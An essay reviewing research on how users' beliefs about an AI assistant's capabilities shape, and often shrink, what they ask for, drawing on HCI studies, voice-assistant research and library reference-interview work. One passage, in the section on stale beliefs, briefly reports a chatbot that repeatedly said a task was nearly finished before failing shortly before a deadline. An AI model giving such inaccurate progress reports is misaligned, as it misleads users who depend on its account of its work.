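# How users' beliefs about an assistant's abilities shape what they ask for

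## Why a request shows both a goal and a belief

People ask an AI assistant for things they think it can do, so the wording of a request depends on both what they want and what they believe about the assistant. Anyone who sees only the words can mistake one for the other. Researchers in human-computer interaction have been writing about these beliefs since the 1980s, long before assistants could act on requests in ordinary language.

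A club secretary wants to combine two mailing lists but thinks the assistant can only write text, so they ask it for a spreadsheet formula that marks duplicate names. This assistant could have opened the file and merged the lists itself. The formula will work, but the secretary will still have to paste one list under the other and delete the marked rows by hand. A clerk in another office types the same request but wants only the formula, perhaps because they are learning to use spreadsheets or because the file is confidential and the assistant shouldn't open it.

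The secretary's underlying goal, meaning what a user wants to achieve by making the request, is the merged list. Their mental model is their working picture of what the assistant does and how it behaves, which may be partial or wrong. Their capability belief is the part of that picture about what the assistant can and cannot do, and here it leaves out editing files. The secretary therefore makes a scaled-down request, which asks for less than the user would have asked for had they known what the assistant can do. The wording alone cannot show whether a request is scaled down, because that depends on what the user would otherwise have asked for. The clerk's sentence is identical, but the clerk's request is not scaled down. If the assistant merged lists in the clerk's file, that would be overreach, which means acting on an assumed goal beyond what the user asked for or would accept. The assistant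 could also overreach with the secretary, for example if two members share a name and the merge silently drops one of them, which no secretary would accept.

### Four possible replies

The assistant can answer the request as it stands, answer it and offer to do a specific larger task, ask the user to clarify what they want before acting, or do the larger task straight away.

| Reply | The secretary, who wants one list | The clerk, who wants the formula |
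|---|---|---|
| Literal answer | Has a working formula, merges by hand, still thinks the assistant only writes text | Has what they wanted |
| Answer plus offer | Has the formula, learns that a merge is possible, must reply once more to get it | Has what they wanted, plus a sentence they did not need |
| Clarifying question | Waits, explains, then gets the merge | Waits, and may have to explain something private, before getting the formula |
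| Larger task | Has the list at once, if the assistant guessed the rule for duplicates correctly | Has an altered file they never asked for |

Asking "What is the formula for?" brings out the user's goal but doesn't change their belief about what the assistant can do. Offering to do something tells the user about an ability and lets them work out whether it serves their goal. A question such as "Shall I merge the lists for you?" does some of both. Choosing among the four options requires estimating how common each sort of user is and how serious each mistake would be. People also disagree about whether an assistant should look beyond the literal request at all.

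### What a mental model contains

The idea that people form mental models of machines is older than chatbots. For his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while thinking aloud. Most of them had used several calculators and mixed up the features. They pressed the clear button repeatedly on machines that did not need clearing, because one rule for every machine was easier to remember than several. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, unstable and usually inaccurate, but must work well enough for the person to get a result.

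One of these users wrote partial sums on paper even though she knew the calculator had a memory, because she was afraid of wiping it by accident. Her mental model included her own likely mistakes as well as the machine's functions. So a person can know about an ability and still not use it, and a capability belief has to cover whether trying the ability will go right as well as whether it exists. Four decades later, *Behavior Latticing* (2026) reported a similar case in its test of a system that infers people's motives from their activity and proposes actions an AI agent could take. One participant said she would find the proposed actions helpful but doubted, from experience, that the agent could carry them out. A request from her would probably have reflected that doubt rather than what she wanted.

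Researchers often separate a functional mental model, which covers what a system does and how to use it, from a structural one, which adds how it works inside. Capability beliefs belong mostly to the functional part. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people one of two videos about a writing assistant, the longer of which also explained how it worked. Each person then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, which made some suggestions containing spelling and grammar errors that the researchers had planted. The people who had seen the explanation found the assistant easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. I would be cautious about the size of this effect, since a pilot with eight people found the opposite, but it does count against the idea that people who understand a system better always use it better.

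Users' beliefs about an assistant show up in how they phrase requests. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 students using Microsoft's Copilot for the first time and asked why they wrote their prompts as they did. Students who thought details get lost in long prompts split the task into several short ones. Those who thought a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer wrote as much as they could. The group was small and the students explained their choices after the fact, but they approached the same tasks in opposite ways and gave their beliefs about Copilot as the reason.

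### Norman's two gulfs

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) offers a way to identify where a user's belief enters a request. It defines a goal as the state a person wishes to reach, and an intention as the decision to act so as to reach it. It also describes two gaps between the person's goals and the machine. The gulf of execution is the distance from what the person wants to the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from what the machine displays to a judgement of whether the goal has been met.

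Norman divides a user's interaction with a system into seven stages: establishing the goal, forming the intention, specifying the actions, executing them, perceiving the new state of the system, interpreting it, and evaluating it against the goal. In the chapter's example, a writer who wants to send a message drafts a letter on a word processor of the time, prints it and dislikes how it looks. "Improve the appearance" becomes "use block paragraphs", which becomes "replace one formatting code with another throughout the file". Each step moves away from what the writer cares about and toward a command the machine accepts.

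The secretary's request developed in the same way. The goal of "one clean list" became the intention to "find the duplicates so that I can delete them", and then the request to "get a formula". The belief that the assistant only writes text shaped the intention, so the secretary had already left out the merge before typing anything. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) argued in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* that people who learn to think in a system's own terms find it easier to use, but that this change "may prevent some intentions from arising at all". They made this point on theoretical grounds and did not test it experimentally.

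### The gulf of envisioning

Today's assistants run on large language models, so a user no longer has to find the right command, and much of the gulf of execution closes. The user still has to form an intention, a stage that earlier research had mostly taken for granted, according to Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*. They define the gulf of envisioning as the difficulty of working out what a language model could do for you, how to ask for it and what to expect back, and they divide it into three gaps.

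The secretary's problem is the capability gap, which the paper describes in more than one way. In the abstract, it means not knowing what the task should be. Later, it means being unable to spell out the procedure for a task, such as deciding what to keep when condensing two pages into one. The secretary has only the first problem, because they could describe how to merge the files but never thought to ask for it.

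If it had come up, the secretary would have faced the instruction gap, which is the difficulty of wording an intention so that the model interprets it correctly. The secretary would have needed to specify which columns to compare and which address to keep when two entries for the same person disagree. Small changes in wording can produce quite different results, so users work out these instructions by trial and error.

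The intentionality gap appears when the user gets the result. Someone who has merged two lists by hand knows roughly how long the new list should be and where the awkward cases were, but someone who has only stated the goal has nothing to check the result against and may accept whatever comes back. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which comes from unclear system feedback. In the intentionality gap, the display may be clear, but the user has never worked out what a good result would look like.

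This is a theory based on cognitive science and an analysis of existing tools, and the paper does not measure how often each gap stops people. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still lists the gulf of envisioning as a core design challenge, and notes that uncertainty about what a model can do has remained even as models have improved.

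### Why a text box shows less than a menu

Norman observed in 1986 that visible options help people form intentions by reminding them of what is possible. A secretary who opens a menu to look for "Sort" may see "Merge lists" and change plans. Menus can also show limits. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) points out that graphical interfaces can disable unavailable options. An empty text box shows neither possibilities nor limits, because it accepts any request and looks the same whatever the user asks for.

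The chat window also looks the same from one product to the next. Benson (2025), in *Chat UI and the invisible sandbox*, remarks that nobody tries to write email in the design program Canva, because it has no address book or "Send" button, whereas separate chat products for making posters, sending email and building web apps all look alike. *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* compares the chat interface to a search box, a login form and a credit card field. Users can tell little from it except that they should type.

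A longer menu would not solve this, because a list of everything a language model can do would be endless. Norman already thought it might be impossible to design a clear conceptual model of a general-purpose system. Chat products show a few example prompts on the opening screen, but Subramonyam and colleagues found these too coarse to plan with.

Users also don't seem to explore widely just because they can type anything. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users, recorded in 2023 and 2024. Users settled on their ways of asking within a handful of sessions and then mostly kept to them. The paper calls this combination of unconstrained input and reduced exploration an "agency paradox". However, it tracked the phrasing that people put around a task, and the tasks themselves varied much more. The finding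 shows that people form habits of asking early, but not that they stop discovering new things to ask for.

### Requests that look alike

A scaled-down request is easy to confuse with other requests that seem to leave something out, such as the vague request "Tidy up my lists." The user may know exactly what they want but not have said it, and one clarifying question will usually reveal it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) studies this case and trains assistants to recover what users omitted without demanding more effort than they are willing to spend on answering.

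A clarifying question helps less when the user's goal is still forming. Someone who says "I ought to do something about these lists" may not yet know what they want done. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) raises this possibility as an objection to systems that settle on one interpretation and act on it. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models such users as having a general direction that becomes concrete once the assistant shows them options. It also acknowledges that real users may start with no direction at all, in which case the assistant has more influence over what they end up wanting.

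The secretary's request is specific and complete, and it has a real, settled goal behind it, so it has neither fault. That makes it look just like the clerk's request, which is small by choice. If both learned that the assistant can edit the file, the secretary would change the request and the clerk would not. This test is imperfect, since people sometimes accept a thing because it was offered. An assistant that guesses without testing can also infer too much from very little evidence. Participants in the *Behavior Latticing* study found some of the system's conclusions about them overblown, and one called them "dramatized".

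### Beliefs that are too high, and too low

The secretary underestimates the assistant, but many people make the opposite mistake. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) studies programmers' prompts that assume an ability the assistant lacks. Seymour and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to overestimate AI agents, but underestimated them if their first experiences exposed a weakness. They also cite a tendency to decide that a model either can or cannot do something, which leaves little room for qualifications such as "usually" or "if the file is small".

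*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models both errors in a worker deciding whether to hand over a task. The AI succeeds with probability $p_a$, but the worker acts on a believed probability $\hat{p}_a$. A worker who overestimates the AI ($\hat{p}_a > p_a$) delegates too much, which can lower the quality of the work, while one who underestimates it ($\hat{p}_a < p_a$) does by hand what the AI could have done. In this model, underestimating the AI also prevents some delegation that would have gone badly.

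One person can make both errors at once. The secretary who thinks the assistant cannot edit a file may also assume that it will remember the lists next month. They will discover the mistake about memory when they ask about the lists and the assistant has no record of them, but they can go on believing that it cannot edit files for much longer, because the formula works.

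## How people come to believe an assistant can or cannot do something

People can learn little from a text box about what an assistant can do, so they rely on what they have already seen and heard. The club secretary's belief that the assistant only writes text may come from the last chatbot they used, from a colleague, or from an error they once got when trying to attach a file.

### Earlier tools

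Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*, asked 63 people what they expected of chatbots before having them ask one about business travel rules. Expectations ranged from simple keyword matching to looking up answers in the person's own account. Each person then got one of three chatbots. One gave a single answer to each question, one led people through every step of a topic, and one judged from the opening message which of these the person wanted. All three used the same set of answers, but whether a person's expectations were right could depend on which chatbot they got. People found what they needed in 50 of 62 conversations with the adaptive chatbot, 35 of 62 with the single-answer one and 26 of 56 with the step-by-step one.

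Many people come to a new assistant from an older one. Of the 20 students whom Seymour and colleagues observed using Copilot, half had used Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, and two had used no conversational AI except Siri. Other people seem to base their expectations on search engines. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, examined a US poll from August 2025 and found a persistent belief that chatbots look their answers up in a database. Mishra worries that people who believe this will trust invented answers. The belief could also lower people's expectations, so that they don't ask a chatbot to do things a reference book can't, such as merging two mailing lists.

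People start by comparing AI to different things. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, about three in ten said AI first made them think of chatbots or a particular brand, and about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction.

### Voice assistants a decade ago

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana, most of them British, in the winter of 2014–15. Nearly all had started by playing with the assistant, asking for jokes and looking for its built-in funny replies. Some then expected it to handle errands just as well. It often misheard them, lost the context from one question to the next, or ran a web search instead. Most users concluded that the assistant couldn't do an important task after it failed two to six times. One woman gave Siri the benefit of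 the doubt at first but then decided it was "always going to be rubbish".

Users kept using their assistants for tasks that had worked, such as weather, alarms and reminders, and dropped others. One PhD student gave up on booking cinema tickets with the assistant after several attempts. Users refused to hand over phone calls more often than any other task, because ringing the wrong person is embarrassing. Half of the users said they did not know what their assistant could do.

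People with little technical knowledge expected more of the assistant at first. When a task failed, they tended to conclude that the assistant could not learn, and they experimented less afterwards. People who understood the difficulty of speech recognition expected less, were more forgiving of failures and kept trying other wordings. People who began with high expectations could therefore end up with fewer uses for the assistant than those who began with modest ones.

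In *What can I help you with?*, Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017) studied people who had tried Siri but rarely used it. The 20 participants, from a university community, did six everyday tasks with Siri and discussed them in small groups the next day. Some had been impressed, but several did not trust Siri even with alarms or calls. One remarked that checking every alarm afterwards probably defeats the purpose of asking. Siri's human manner also led participants to compare it with a human assistant, and they doubted that it could schedule meetings or remember what they had told it. They avoided Siri partly because they expected little of it, but also because they felt foolish talking to a phone on the bus and worried about what Apple did with their recordings.

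Both groups were small, so they can't show how common these beliefs were. But many of the beliefs were accurate at the time. For example, one of Luger and Sellen's users could ask Siri about today's weather but could not follow up by asking about tomorrow's.

Assistants that run on language models keep track of a conversation and accept requests in almost any wording. Some also work as agents and carry out a task over many steps using other software. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes people trying such agents for the first time. One participant expected to have to supply the source material for a set of slides, but the agent did the research and made the slides. These systems still make mistakes, but someone who judges them by what Siri could do in 2015 won't ask for most of what they can do now.

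### A human voice and manner

Siri's jokes misled people about what it could do because a person who can joke can usually handle simple tasks too. Luger and Sellen noticed that users of Google Now, which had less personality, treated it as a search tool and had more accurate expectations. The products also differed in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of personality.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, assigned 470 US adults without AI expertise to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video rated the models' cognitive abilities, such as remembering and reasoning, at 5.00 on a seven-point scale, against 4.47 for everyone else. They also rated the models' emotional capacities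 higher. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the abilities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had inferred some abilities on their own.

Trust in the models' output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), so crediting a system with a richer mind did not make people trust its work more. The tool and machine videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. When people decide what to ask for, being told what a system is useful for may matter more than its having a friendly persona.

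A voice mode can also lead people to judge an assistant by the wrong model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people would assume. An AI you can talk to feels like it should be the smartest one. Anyone who judged ChatGPT by its voice mode alone would have underestimated the rest of the product.

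*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) cites a driving-simulator study in which people thought a system was more intelligent when it was more transparent. An assistant that explains its reasons may therefore seem more capable, whether or not the reasons are good.

### Descriptions and other people's stories

An advertisement can set people's expectations of an assistant before they use it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of description alone, using a travel-planning "bot". They told each participant that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, or gave no description. Customer-support workers secretly typed the bot's replies, without knowing which description the participant had read.

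Before the chat, people who had read that the bot was like an executive or a professional expected a usability of 3.10 out of 5, and those who had read that it was like a toddler or a teenager expected 2.41. People who had read no description expected 2.99, so by default they expected a fairly capable bot. After the chat, people rated the supposed toddler or teenager higher for usability, at 4.02, than the supposed executive or professional, at 3.58. Those who had expected less were also more willing to keep using the bot. The researchers think that people judged the service against their expectations, so the same good service seemed better to those who had expected less.

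Makers still have reason not to undersell their assistants. Everyone in the experiment had to use the bot, including people who expected little of it. In a further study by the same researchers, potential users preferred to try the systems that sounded more competent. A bot that calls itself a toddler will therefore attract fewer users, though it may please those who try it.

Other people's stories can shape what users believe an assistant can do, just as advertisements can. One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees had heard that her assistant had trouble with accents, and guessed that it had trouble with hers. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes people who base their opinion of AI on silly mistakes by the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode. Clips of these mistakes also circulate on social media, where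 watching a chatbot get an easy question wrong is more entertaining than watching it do a routine task such as merging a spreadsheet.

### Generalising from a few answers

Someone who has used an assistant for a week has seen it try only a small part of what it can do, and has to guess the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. The function takes a question and a model's answer to it, and returns a person's belief about whether the model will answer a different question correctly.

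To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer some question $x$ correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered another question, $x'$, and gave a new estimate for $x$. If $b$ is the person's belief that model $f$ will succeed, the change in belief is

$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f).$$

The survey did not name any models. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot, most random pairs of questions produced no change in people's beliefs, since people infer little about a model's arithmetic from a right answer about a sitcom. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, using earlier responses to choose pairs that were more likely to shift beliefs, and ended with 18,972 examples.

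They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when a belief would change. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, in line with a pattern in the survey. Failures on easy questions seemed to matter most. BERT predicted that someone who sees a model fail a basic question about colour is likely to revise their view of its ability in chemistry, while seeing it answer the same question correctly changes little.

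Generalising in this way can make a stronger model less useful than a weaker one. In the paper's example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Users of the weaker model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. Users of the stronger model see it do multivariable calculus, assume it can do all mathematics, and give it single-variable questions too. If they ask all three kinds of question equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

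Vafa and colleagues looked for this problem in eight real models by scoring how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's answers. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, a belief $b$ earns

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = yb + \alpha(1 - y)(1 - b).$$

The score gives credit when people are confident in a model's right answers or doubt its wrong ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much the doubt counts. Each $\alpha$ corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when they think it is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ likely to be right. For a user with a 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.569. For a user with a 99% threshold, where mistakes are very serious, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392.

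That last difference is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, so it is close to people's average doubt about those questions. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, the predicted belief in an answer that turned out wrong was a little over 60%. The score also adjusts for the number of errors, so making fewer errors does not improve GPT-4's score. The result is better evidence that people could not tell where any of these models would fail than that GPT-4 was much worse to rely on.

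Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, find that people judge what an AI can do partly by how hard the task would be for a human. On 414 school mathematics problems, an early version of ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but the problems ChatGPT failed were no harder for people than the ones it solved. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though this expectation was about half as strong as it was for another person. They also lowered their estimate of how well it would do more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

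People can continue to misjudge an AI's abilities even after practice with feedback. In one experiment, people made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. Humans did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. But 34% of participants ended up giving the AI every problem when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

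Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents some useless answers from a real chatbot for parenting advice. Some errors were stranger than others. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Neither answer helps, but a human adviser who recommended baby food would seem far less competent. Among parents who saw the stranger kind of error, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind. The chatbot was in fact highly accurate overall.

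How far people generalise depends on which abilities they think are related. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people carry a judgement from mathematics to physics, but not to literature, because they see the first two as related. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. A secretary who sees an assistant miscount the names on a list could easily conclude that it cannot merge two lists either.

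### Where people overestimate current models, and where they underestimate them

People expect AI to save more time than it does, especially on easy tasks. Participants in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) predicted that AI would speed up 18 of 24 tasks, but people finished significantly faster with it on only three. These were summarising a long article, editing a long text and finding ten other words for "enjoy". AI help saved about 26 seconds on average on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones.

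People use AI for small jobs more than they expect to. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that almost nobody said they would use AI to find one synonym for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task used it.

Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much time an assistant saves them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers predicted that AI tools would make them 24% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the programmers still believed they had been about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since, so they may no longer slow programmers down, but the experiment still shows that people who can do the work themselves can misjudge whether AI helped.

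Users can easily overestimate an assistant's accuracy when they cannot check its answers. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), participants often mistook wrong answers for right ones, and when they disagreed with the AI, they sometimes doubted their own judgement. ChatGPT users in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally spot errors, especially in subjects they knew. Some had expected high accuracy at first but grew cautious after noticing mistakes.

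When users underestimate an assistant, they seem to underestimate how much of a job it can take on. The evidence for this is thinner and consists mostly of remarks, such as the one from the participant who was surprised to get finished slides. Surveys are hard to interpret on this point. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), fewer than 30% of Americans thought that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, which could be an underestimate of its abilities or sensible caution.

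*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that most non-users thought poorly of AI's capabilities, while casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. Only 6.5% of the participants were non-users, and few of them had any experience to judge by. People who expect little from AI may also be less likely to take it up, so the difference does not show that using it changed anyone's mind. In the poll that Mishra analysed, users were no more likely than non-users to know that chatbots can make things up (49% compared with 52%).

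### Why beliefs go stale

A belief about an assistant can be accurate when it forms and wrong six months later, because the assistant has changed and the person has not checked. Willison (2023) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had found that almost everyone in a typical audience had used the free version of ChatGPT but almost no one had used the stronger GPT-4. The gap between weaker and stronger versions had widened by April 2026, when Karpathy contrasted ChatGPT's voice mode, which made mistakes on simple questions, with a paid coding agent that could spend an hour restructuring software.

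A low estimate of an assistant's ability can persist after the assistant improves. Suppose a person hands over a task only when they think it has at least a 50% chance of success. They start out believing the chance is two in three, about as firmly as if they had seen two successes and one failure. After two real failures, their estimate falls to two in five, or 40%, and they stop asking. The next model may succeed 95% of the time, but their estimate stays at 40% because they learn only from attempts they make. An overestimate, like the secretary's about memory, is less likely to last, unless the user cannot see the failures.

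The person in this calculation weighs the evidence correctly, but real people often do not. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests that people react too little to both successes and failures. Someone who has seen a model invent one answer may keep doubting it after many correct ones. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

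People may also learn what an assistant can do more easily in experiments than in ordinary use. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people each saw 30 answers from an AI. Each time, they decided whether to use the AI and then learned whether the answer was correct, even if they had turned the AI down. In ordinary use, a secretary who has stopped attaching files gets no feedback on whether the assistant can handle them.

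People do not always stop using an assistant after it fails. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), people who felt that AI let them do more kept using it after serious errors. In one case, a chatbot had repeatedly reported that a task was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting the work was for. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who had just received AI advice that seemed obviously wrong to them changed their estimate on the next task 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between people, rounds and recommendations.

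Given these findings, a person's belief about one task could become outdated while they keep using the assistant for others. The student who gave up on cinema tickets still used Siri for directions. Such regular use feels like experience with the assistant, but it doesn't show the person whether the assistant can now do the task they abandoned.

News of an update can prompt users to try again. Some of Luger and Sellen's users noticed better speech recognition after updates, though they were often unsure how much of the improvement they had imagined. But trying again does not necessarily lead to accurate beliefs. In a theoretical model of a technology that improves over time, Dreyfuss and Raux find that people who judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans adopt AI too late, and then use it too widely, including for tasks that humans do better.

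## How low expectations shrink a request

A user who doubts an assistant's abilities may not ask at all, or may ask for one step of a task and do the rest alone. They may ask for a familiar kind of output instead of what they need, or use simpler language than they would with a person. Librarians noticed most of these habits long before chat assistants existed, because people at a reference desk tend to ask for what they think a library can supply.

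### Taylor's four levels of need

Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described four levels through which a need for information passes before it reaches a librarian:

1. The visceral need is the actual need, which the person may not be aware of. It may be only a vague dissatisfaction that they could not put into words.
2. The conscious need is the person's own mental description of what they are unsure about. If they tried to explain it to a colleague, they would probably ramble.
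3. The formalized need is a clear statement of the question in concrete terms.
4. The compromised need is the question that the person puts to the library, "recast in anticipation of what the files can deliver". By this stage they are thinking in terms of books, reports, drawings and tables.

A belief about the library has its clearest effect between the third level, the formalized need, and the fourth, the compromised need. The club secretary could state the formalized need, which is to turn two mailing lists into one. Instead, the secretary asks for a spreadsheet formula, a compromised request based on the belief that the assistant only writes text. Someone who merely feels that the club's records are a mess is still at the first or second level.

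Taylor interviewed librarians who served engineers and researchers, and they described first questions that were far from what the person needed. One person asked for an address from a directory, and the conversation turned into a search for information on moulds. Another asked for a copy of the magazine *Aviation Week* while working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. A third wanted to check whether a place called P existed, but turned out to need information on rat repellents. A librarian could have answered all three requests without learning what the person was working on.

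People who did not know the librarian well tended to open with a precise request, sometimes for a particular publication, while those who saw the librarian as a colleague could start with their problem. "For most people, I am the information system," one librarian told Taylor. A person who thinks of the librarian as part of the filing system will ask for something in the files. Taylor also suspected that people were embarrassed by their ignorance, since those who could not define what they wanted often asked very specific questions.

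In a note, Taylor credits the four levels to a 1961 paper by James Perry and his own 1962 article, so they did not come from these interviews. Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, points out that part of the study's great influence comes from passages not based on its research. She also finds too little detail to judge the research itself, because the article does not explain how Taylor chose the librarians or analysed what they told him. In the longer report behind the article, Taylor (1967) thanks staff at organisations such as Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation, whose library users were not typical. The levels usefully describe how a request takes shape, but they do not show how often people compromise.

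### How often the first question differs from the need

Other researchers did count. Cole's *Some Characteristics of Reference Work* (1946) analyses 1,026 questions that librarians had written down in 1941, most of them in the Chicago area. Halldorsson and Murfin's *The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview* (1977) cites a later count from a university library. For *User revealment* (1999), Nordlie recorded conversations between readers and librarians at a Norwegian public library.

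| Source | Type of library | How often the first question differed from the need |
|---|---|---|
| Cole | Public | 5 of 467 readers (about 1%) |
| Cole | Academic | 45 readers (nearly 21%) |
| Cole | Special, such as business and technical libraries | Nearly 11% of readers |
| Halldorsson and Murfin, citing the later count | Academic | 25% of questions |
| Nordlie | Public | Readers substantially changed 60–70% of their questions during the conversation |

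The two public-library figures are far apart, probably because the researchers collected them differently. Cole relied on busy librarians to notice a mismatch and record it. A librarian who handed over the requested book and heard no complaint would have had nothing to report, so Cole's figures are likely to be too low. Nordlie worked from audio recordings but transcribed only 50 of 170 conversations, choosing those in which the reader and the librarian had discussed the question. That choice pushes the figure up. If none of the other 120 readers changed their question, the share who did would be about 20% across all 170 conversations, close to the two academic counts.

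One of Nordlie's readers asked for material on events in 1895. She wanted short pieces for a speech for the hundredth birthday of her great-grandmother, who was born that year. The librarian began with general histories of the nineteenth century, but the reader eventually left with photocopies of the local newspaper from 1895. Another reader asked for a book on dragon ships and stave churches when he needed a picture of a ship's figurehead for a dragon-boat festival.

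These first questions were too broad, while those Taylor's librarians described were mostly too narrow. Both kinds fit what people can see in a library, individual publications arranged under general subjects. Nordlie found that readers also started too broadly when they searched a computer catalogue in Oslo without help. Only about a quarter of searches on a topic began with a term as specific as the reader's interest. One reader interested in medieval British government first typed "Britain" and got 545 results. Nordlie suggests that readers may have been matching their words to the broad subject headings they expected the catalogue to use.

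These figures don't measure how many readers changed their question because of what they believed about the library. Most of Nordlie's readers could describe their need in detail with little prompting, so an inability to express it doesn't explain why they left it out at first. They may have done so because of their beliefs about the library or out of ordinary manners, since few people open a conversation with a stranger by talking about their great-grandmother. Readers asking on someone else's behalf gave a fuller account at the start. They may have felt less exposed, but they had also already discussed the question with the person who sent them. Nordlie could not separate these explanations.

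### Not asking

People make several choices before they reach a reference desk, and counts of reference questions don't include them. According to Taylor, a person first decides whether to ask a colleague or look in published sources, then whether to go to the library, and then whether to ask a librarian or search alone. The last choice depends mostly on how effective that person thinks the staff are and on their experience of "this or any other library".

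A librarian at one of the specialised libraries told Taylor about people who stood diffidently at the desk and apologised for interrupting. The librarian blamed the school, public and college libraries they had grown up with, which generally did not provide this kind of help. Given that experience, it was reasonable for the visitors to expect little help, but they were wrong about this library.

People also hold back questions for reasons unrelated to the helper's ability. *Voices from the Other Side*, a study of library users across New Zealand, found that people did not ask questions when the staff member looked bored or unapproachable. Similarly, some people avoided Siri because they felt foolish talking to a phone on the bus. When a user never asks an assistant for something, an observer cannot tell whether the user doubted the assistant, disliked asking or didn't need it.

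### Asking for one step

People who have always done a task by hand know it as a series of steps, and may ask for help with one step without considering handing over the whole task. *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (Hoefer, 2025) describes an example from an 18-person test of TellTime, a calendar that uses a language model to turn a spoken account of someone's day into calendar entries. TellTime could usually handle a long, rambling account with events out of order, but one participant dictated a single event at a time. When this participant thought about how to schedule a day, making one event came to mind first, as on an ordinary calendar.

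This participant's habit of entering events separately was enough to produce the smaller request, even if they didn't expect TellTime to fail with a longer account. The secretary, too, might ask for a formula just because finding duplicates has always been the first step.

Even a person who considers both requests can sensibly choose the smaller one. Suppose the secretary thinks a formula would save 15 minutes, take 2 minutes to ask for and have a 90% chance of working. Asking for it would then save an average of $0.9 \times 15 - 2 = 11.5$ minutes. A full merge would save 30 minutes but take 5 minutes to request, because the secretary would have to attach the files and explain how to treat duplicates. If the secretary thinks the merge has a chance $p$ of working, asking for it would save an average of $30p - 5$ minutes, which is more than 11.5 only when $p$ is above 55%.

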